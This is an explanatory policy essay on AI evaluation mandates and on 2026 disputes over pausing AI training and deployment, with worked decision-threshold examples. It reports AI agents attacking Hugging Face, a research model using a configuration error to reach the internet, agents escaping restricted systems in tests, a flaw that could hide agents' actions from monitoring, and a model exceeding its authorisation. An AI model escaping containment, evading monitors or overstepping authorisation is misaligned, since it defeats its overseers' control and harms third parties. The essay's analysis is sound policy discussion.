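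A weak test may also do more harm than no test if people trust it too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous. Without a required test, companies and customers take precautions, such as watching models closely and limiting what they can do, so only 50 of the dangerous models cause harm. Now suppose the law requires a test that catches 30 of the 100 and never fails a safe model. A model that passes still has about a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10. If people treat a pass as proof of safety and drop their precautions, all 70 dangerous models that passed will cause harm.

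| | Harmful models if people keep their precautions | Harmful models if people drop them after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No required test | 50 | Does not apply |
| Test catches 30 per cent of dangerous models | 35 | 70 |
| Test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models | 20 | 40 |

In this example, a test that leads people to drop their precautions does more harm than good if it catches fewer dangerous models than the precautions would have stopped. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models current tests would catch, so an opponent can reasonably fear that a mandate introduced now would have the result in the middle row.

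### What supporters can reply

A law can require evaluation without fixing the method. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to use protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so its requirements should change as methods improve. Charlton's approach has the same aim. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's rules every year (Governor of California, 2025).

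The less a law specifies, the more it relies on the regulator to tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one, and the easier it is for a company with good lawyers to defend a superficial one. The immaturity of evaluation methods is a strong objection to a detailed list of tests, and a weaker but still real objection to a general duty.

Legislators can also reduce false assurance by requiring companies to keep monitoring models that pass, making evaluators publish what they did not test, and refusing to treat a pass as a defence when a model causes harm. In the example, a test that catches only 30 per cent of dangerous models still prevents harm from 15 of them, provided people keep their precautions. Voluntary tests can mislead people too. The European think tank interface compares relying on internal assessments to letting developers write and grade their own tests. It also points out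 that the EU required yearly outside audits of very large online platforms when few organisations could yet carry them out.

Waiting may not produce better methods either. Evaluators can learn to test the most powerful models only if they have access to them, and companies currently decide who gets access. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Waiting is also risky because, if AI suddenly becomes much more capable, it could be too late to reduce the danger. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee took this point from an international report on AI safety.

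The strength of this reply depends on how soon evaluators can improve. The Illinois audits and California's register will produce some evidence, but audits of company promises will not show how many dangerous models a test misses. To measure that, regulators would need to record evaluators' conclusions about each model before release and compare them with the serious incidents that followed. Supporters of a mandate, and opponents who object that the tests are unreliable, could say now what share of missed dangerous models would change their position.

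## The dispute over pausing AI deployment

An evaluation that finds a dangerous model protects people only if somebody then holds the model back. In 2026 AI companies, their employees and governments argued about when to do that, and people on all sides talked of "pausing" or "slowing" AI. They used those words for at least four proposals:

- A company holds back one model, by delaying its release or limiting who can use it, and carries on training others.
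- A company pauses training, so it stops making more capable models for a while but keeps selling the ones it has.
- Several companies or countries agree to slow down together.
- A law or regulator imposes a pause on release, on training or on both.

Holding back one model is a deployment pause, and stopping training is a development pause. An agreement or a law could require either.

A comparison in Observer shows why some people want to pause only deployment. Drug companies constantly develop compounds that could hurt people, but they must test a drug before selling it. Likewise, AI companies could keep developing models as fast as they like and take more care over when to release them. This works only if a company can contain the models it is studying. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested at OpenAI, so delaying a release would not have stopped them. A deployment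 pause protects better against people misusing a model than against a model escaping from its developer's computers.

Calls for a pause go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The companies did not pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that today's models are different, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Someone could therefore reject the 2023 pause and support a slowdown in 2026 because AI had become more capable, without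 changing their other views.

### Who wants which pause

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

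6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a report that the signatories of an open letter wanted the government to slow AI down. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they had not called for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, who supports the request, also reads it as a call to prepare for slowing down later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee who thought the current pace was fine could have signed, so the signatures do not show how many signatories wanted a slowdown in July.

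Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

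He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Yet in the same essay he proposed a law that would let officials block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Reporters could therefore truthfully write either that Amodei opposes a pause or that he wants the state to be able to impose one.

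Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier". On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. Companies could relax these limits as safety measures improved. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that, unlike Amodei, they did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

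Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he also cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. But export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

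| | Holding back particular models | Slowing the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months | Supports it, but opposes a complete stop |
| Altman | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Supports it |
| Zuckerberg | Meta delayed a Muse model | Doubts that it is necessary |
| Trump | US officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Opposes it |

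These four men, or the organisations they lead, have all paused AI in the sense of holding back a model that seemed dangerous, but they are evenly split on slowing the whole industry.

Others want much more than any of them. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. A poll asking whether Amodei's plan was right would put Lifland and Trump on the same side.

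### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI developers that they might soon need to slow down, but that no company could risk doing so alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had done so. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

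In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so each could speed up again at any time.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

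The results suggest that the 11 days were useful, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

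OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back models "like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had resumed training by then, so the deployment pause outlasted the development pause.

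In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and more confidence that it would behave as intended.

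The pause was much narrower than it may sound. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. It also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, notes that two new Anthropic models came out on 9 November. The article adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. It still argues that the company moved something in its schedule, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

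### How people who agree on the risk can disagree on the pause

Suppose that delaying the most powerful AI models by a year would cost society 3 units, mostly because medical treatments and other benefits would arrive later. Suppose also that an AI disaster would do 200 units of harm. (These figures are invented.)

If all the leading companies paused together, they would have time to fix some of the problems, and the pause would avert a quarter of the harm, or 50 units. The action threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert:

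3 / 50 = 6 per cent

If one company paused while its rivals carried on, its pause would avert only a twentieth of the harm, or 10 units:

3 / 10 = 30 per cent

Two officials might agree that the chance of a disaster is 15 per cent. If one expects the other companies to join the pause, she should support it, because the threshold for supporting it is then 6 per cent. Her colleague, who expects them to carry on, should oppose it, because his threshold is 30 per cent. More research into how dangerous AI is would not settle their disagreement unless it moved their shared estimate below 6 per cent or above 30. They would learn more by finding out what the other companies intended to do.

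The officials could also be unsure whether the rivals will join. If the chance of that is q, the pause averts 50q + 10(1 − q) units on average. At a 15 per cent risk, a pause that costs 3 units must avert at least 20 to be worthwhile, which requires q to be at least 25 per cent. So if both officials put that chance at one in three, they should support the pause, even though they think the rivals probably won't join.

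People who disagree about the risk may or may not disagree about a pause, depending on which pause they have in mind.

| Two people's estimates of the risk | All companies pause (threshold 6 per cent) | One company pauses (threshold 30 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 25 per cent | Both in favour | Both opposed |
| 10 and 40 per cent | Both in favour | Divided |
| 2 and 20 per cent | Divided | Both opposed |
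| 2 and 40 per cent | Divided | Divided |

A pause by one company might increase the chance of a disaster by letting a less careful rival take the lead. If it did, no estimate of the risk would justify the pause. This is one possible defence of Anthropic's change in February, but its weakness is that every company can see itself as the careful one.

How much harm a pause prevents also depends on how long the safety work takes. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Lifland is right, a short pause would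 achieve little even if every American company joined. Both men fear AI enough to want it to slow down, and they disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take.

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a full pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, suggests separating these reasons by asking Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. If he said yes, his objection would be about rivals, and a reliable agreement could answer it. Otherwise, his other two reasons would have to justify his opposition on their own.

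### Two opposite conclusions from the same division

People on both sides cite experts' disagreement about the dangers of AI, some to argue that governments should not pause its deployment and others to argue that companies should not deploy it.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a model next month, and the experts it consults are evenly split over whether the model is safe. If their disagreement counts against blocking the release, it counts equally against allowing it. The symmetry objection therefore applies here too, and the split alone does not favour either option.

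Each argument relies on an unstated rule about who has to prove their case. Under the first, a company may act until others show that doing so is dangerous, while under the second it must first show that doing so is safe. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a petition that made the second rule explicit. The petition called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories.

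The size of the possible harm can justify a rule like that. Suppose a disaster in the example would do 2,000 units of harm instead of 200. The threshold then falls to 0.6 per cent if all the companies pause and to 3 per cent if only one does. If half the experts put the risk at 1 per cent and half at 20 per cent, a regulator who trusts both halves equally should put it at 10.5 per cent, which is far above both thresholds. Release would be the better choice only if nearly all the experts agreed that the risk was tiny.

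The opposite rule can be right if delay does enough harm. Suppose the disaster would again do 200 units of harm, but the delay would do 30 instead of 3, perhaps because AI was about to produce cures for several common diseases. The threshold would then be 60 per cent if all the companies paused. If only one did, the pause would do 30 units of harm and prevent at most 10, so it would not be worthwhile even if disaster were certain. With an estimate of 10.5 per cent, release would now be the better choice.

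With the original figures, the same estimate is above the 6 per cent threshold but below the 30 per cent threshold, so a regulator who takes both groups of experts equally seriously should support a pause by everyone and oppose a pause by one company.

### Which option is the default

People who want to keep the status quo when experts disagree must first decide what the status quo is. American companies can generally release an AI model unless somebody stops them, so a legal pause would be a change. By contrast, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

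Amodei proposes different defaults for releasing a model and for using it to improve its successors. A company could release a model unless officials found the risk unacceptable. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a similar proposal that Amodei made in June, under which the state could also reverse a release. But Amodei also wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.

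Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees it as a first step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance. The company still allows safety research during the 14 days. The Tech Trenches article objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

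"As they are" could also refer either to what companies do or to what AI can do. Training models at the usual rate continues current practice but makes AI more capable, while pausing changes the practice but leaves AI much as it is. Someone who dislikes rapid change could choose either. The same ambiguity arises when a minimum wage stays at the same figure while prices rise.

### What a company can undo

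A company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and restored access some weeks later, so both the release and the pause were reversible. But withdrawing a model does not repair the damage from a cyberattack already carried out with it, and a company cannot take back a model after a thief has copied its weights. Companies therefore have a reason to improve their security before they train a model that others will want to steal, which was one of Anthropic's aims in delaying its next model.

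A pause is also easy to end, as OpenAI showed in October, but some of its effects may be permanent. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, a long pause would mean more deaths like that. A company or country that loses its lead may also not regain it.

These losses grow with the length of the pause, so a pause of a few weeks is easier to justify than one of several years, especially if the company can say what it hopes to learn. OpenAI's 11-day pause gave it a list of flaws to fix. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders could judge that decision better if Anthropic had published the standard it was trying to meet.

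But short pauses are a poor answer to problems that take years to solve. If Lifland is right, stopping for six weeks and then resuming at full speed would leave most of the risk in place. Repeated short pauses could also make people think the companies had the danger under control.

### How interests affect each voice

Amodei and Altman think the AI industry should slow down, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees. Nvidia sells chips for training and running AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. If someone in his position would oppose 95 per cent of unwise slowdowns and 90 per cent of wise ones, his opposition multiplies the odds that a slowdown is unwise by only about 1.06.

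Those who favour a slowdown have interests too. UA.News quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would benefit the leading AI companies because each new generation of models costs them far more than the last. Rules that apply to everyone could also protect the leaders from competition. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain such rules. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have examined the commercial interests behind the company's policy proposals. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious, arguing that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and most people distrust the industry.

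A company's support for a slowdown that would bind its rivals is therefore weak evidence that the slowdown is wise. A pause it undertakes alone is better evidence that its leaders are worried, because rivals can overtake it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes this case for the company's September pause. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes its claim that the pause came at a "real competitive cost". But even a company that pauses alone may gain a reputation for caution. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose on the day of the announcement. The Tech Trenches article leaves open how much the essay contributed to the rise, because many investment funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

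A company's failure to slow down also does not necessarily mean that its executives oppose a slowdown. Competitors who agree to limit their output may break laws against cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Executives who want one may therefore be waiting for the government to permit it.

National interests affect the dispute in a similar way. According to Observer, China has voiced concern that American AI leaders are calling for a slowdown to stop it from catching up. China would have a motive to say this whether or not it was true, but the suspicion has some basis. In a paper about 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. American officials who reject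 a slowdown because China might overtake the United States also have an interest in the outcome.

China's objection is good evidence about whether it would join a slowdown, though poor evidence about how dangerous AI is. In the example, China's participation could determine whether the threshold was closer to 6 per cent or to 30. A rival's opposition can therefore make a pause less worthwhile even if everything the rival believes about AI is false, just as a ban on watering gardens saves less water if residents intend to ignore it.

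Governments may be able to change each other's intentions. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them build some trust. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China then refused and seemed determined to race ahead, he would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing their lead.
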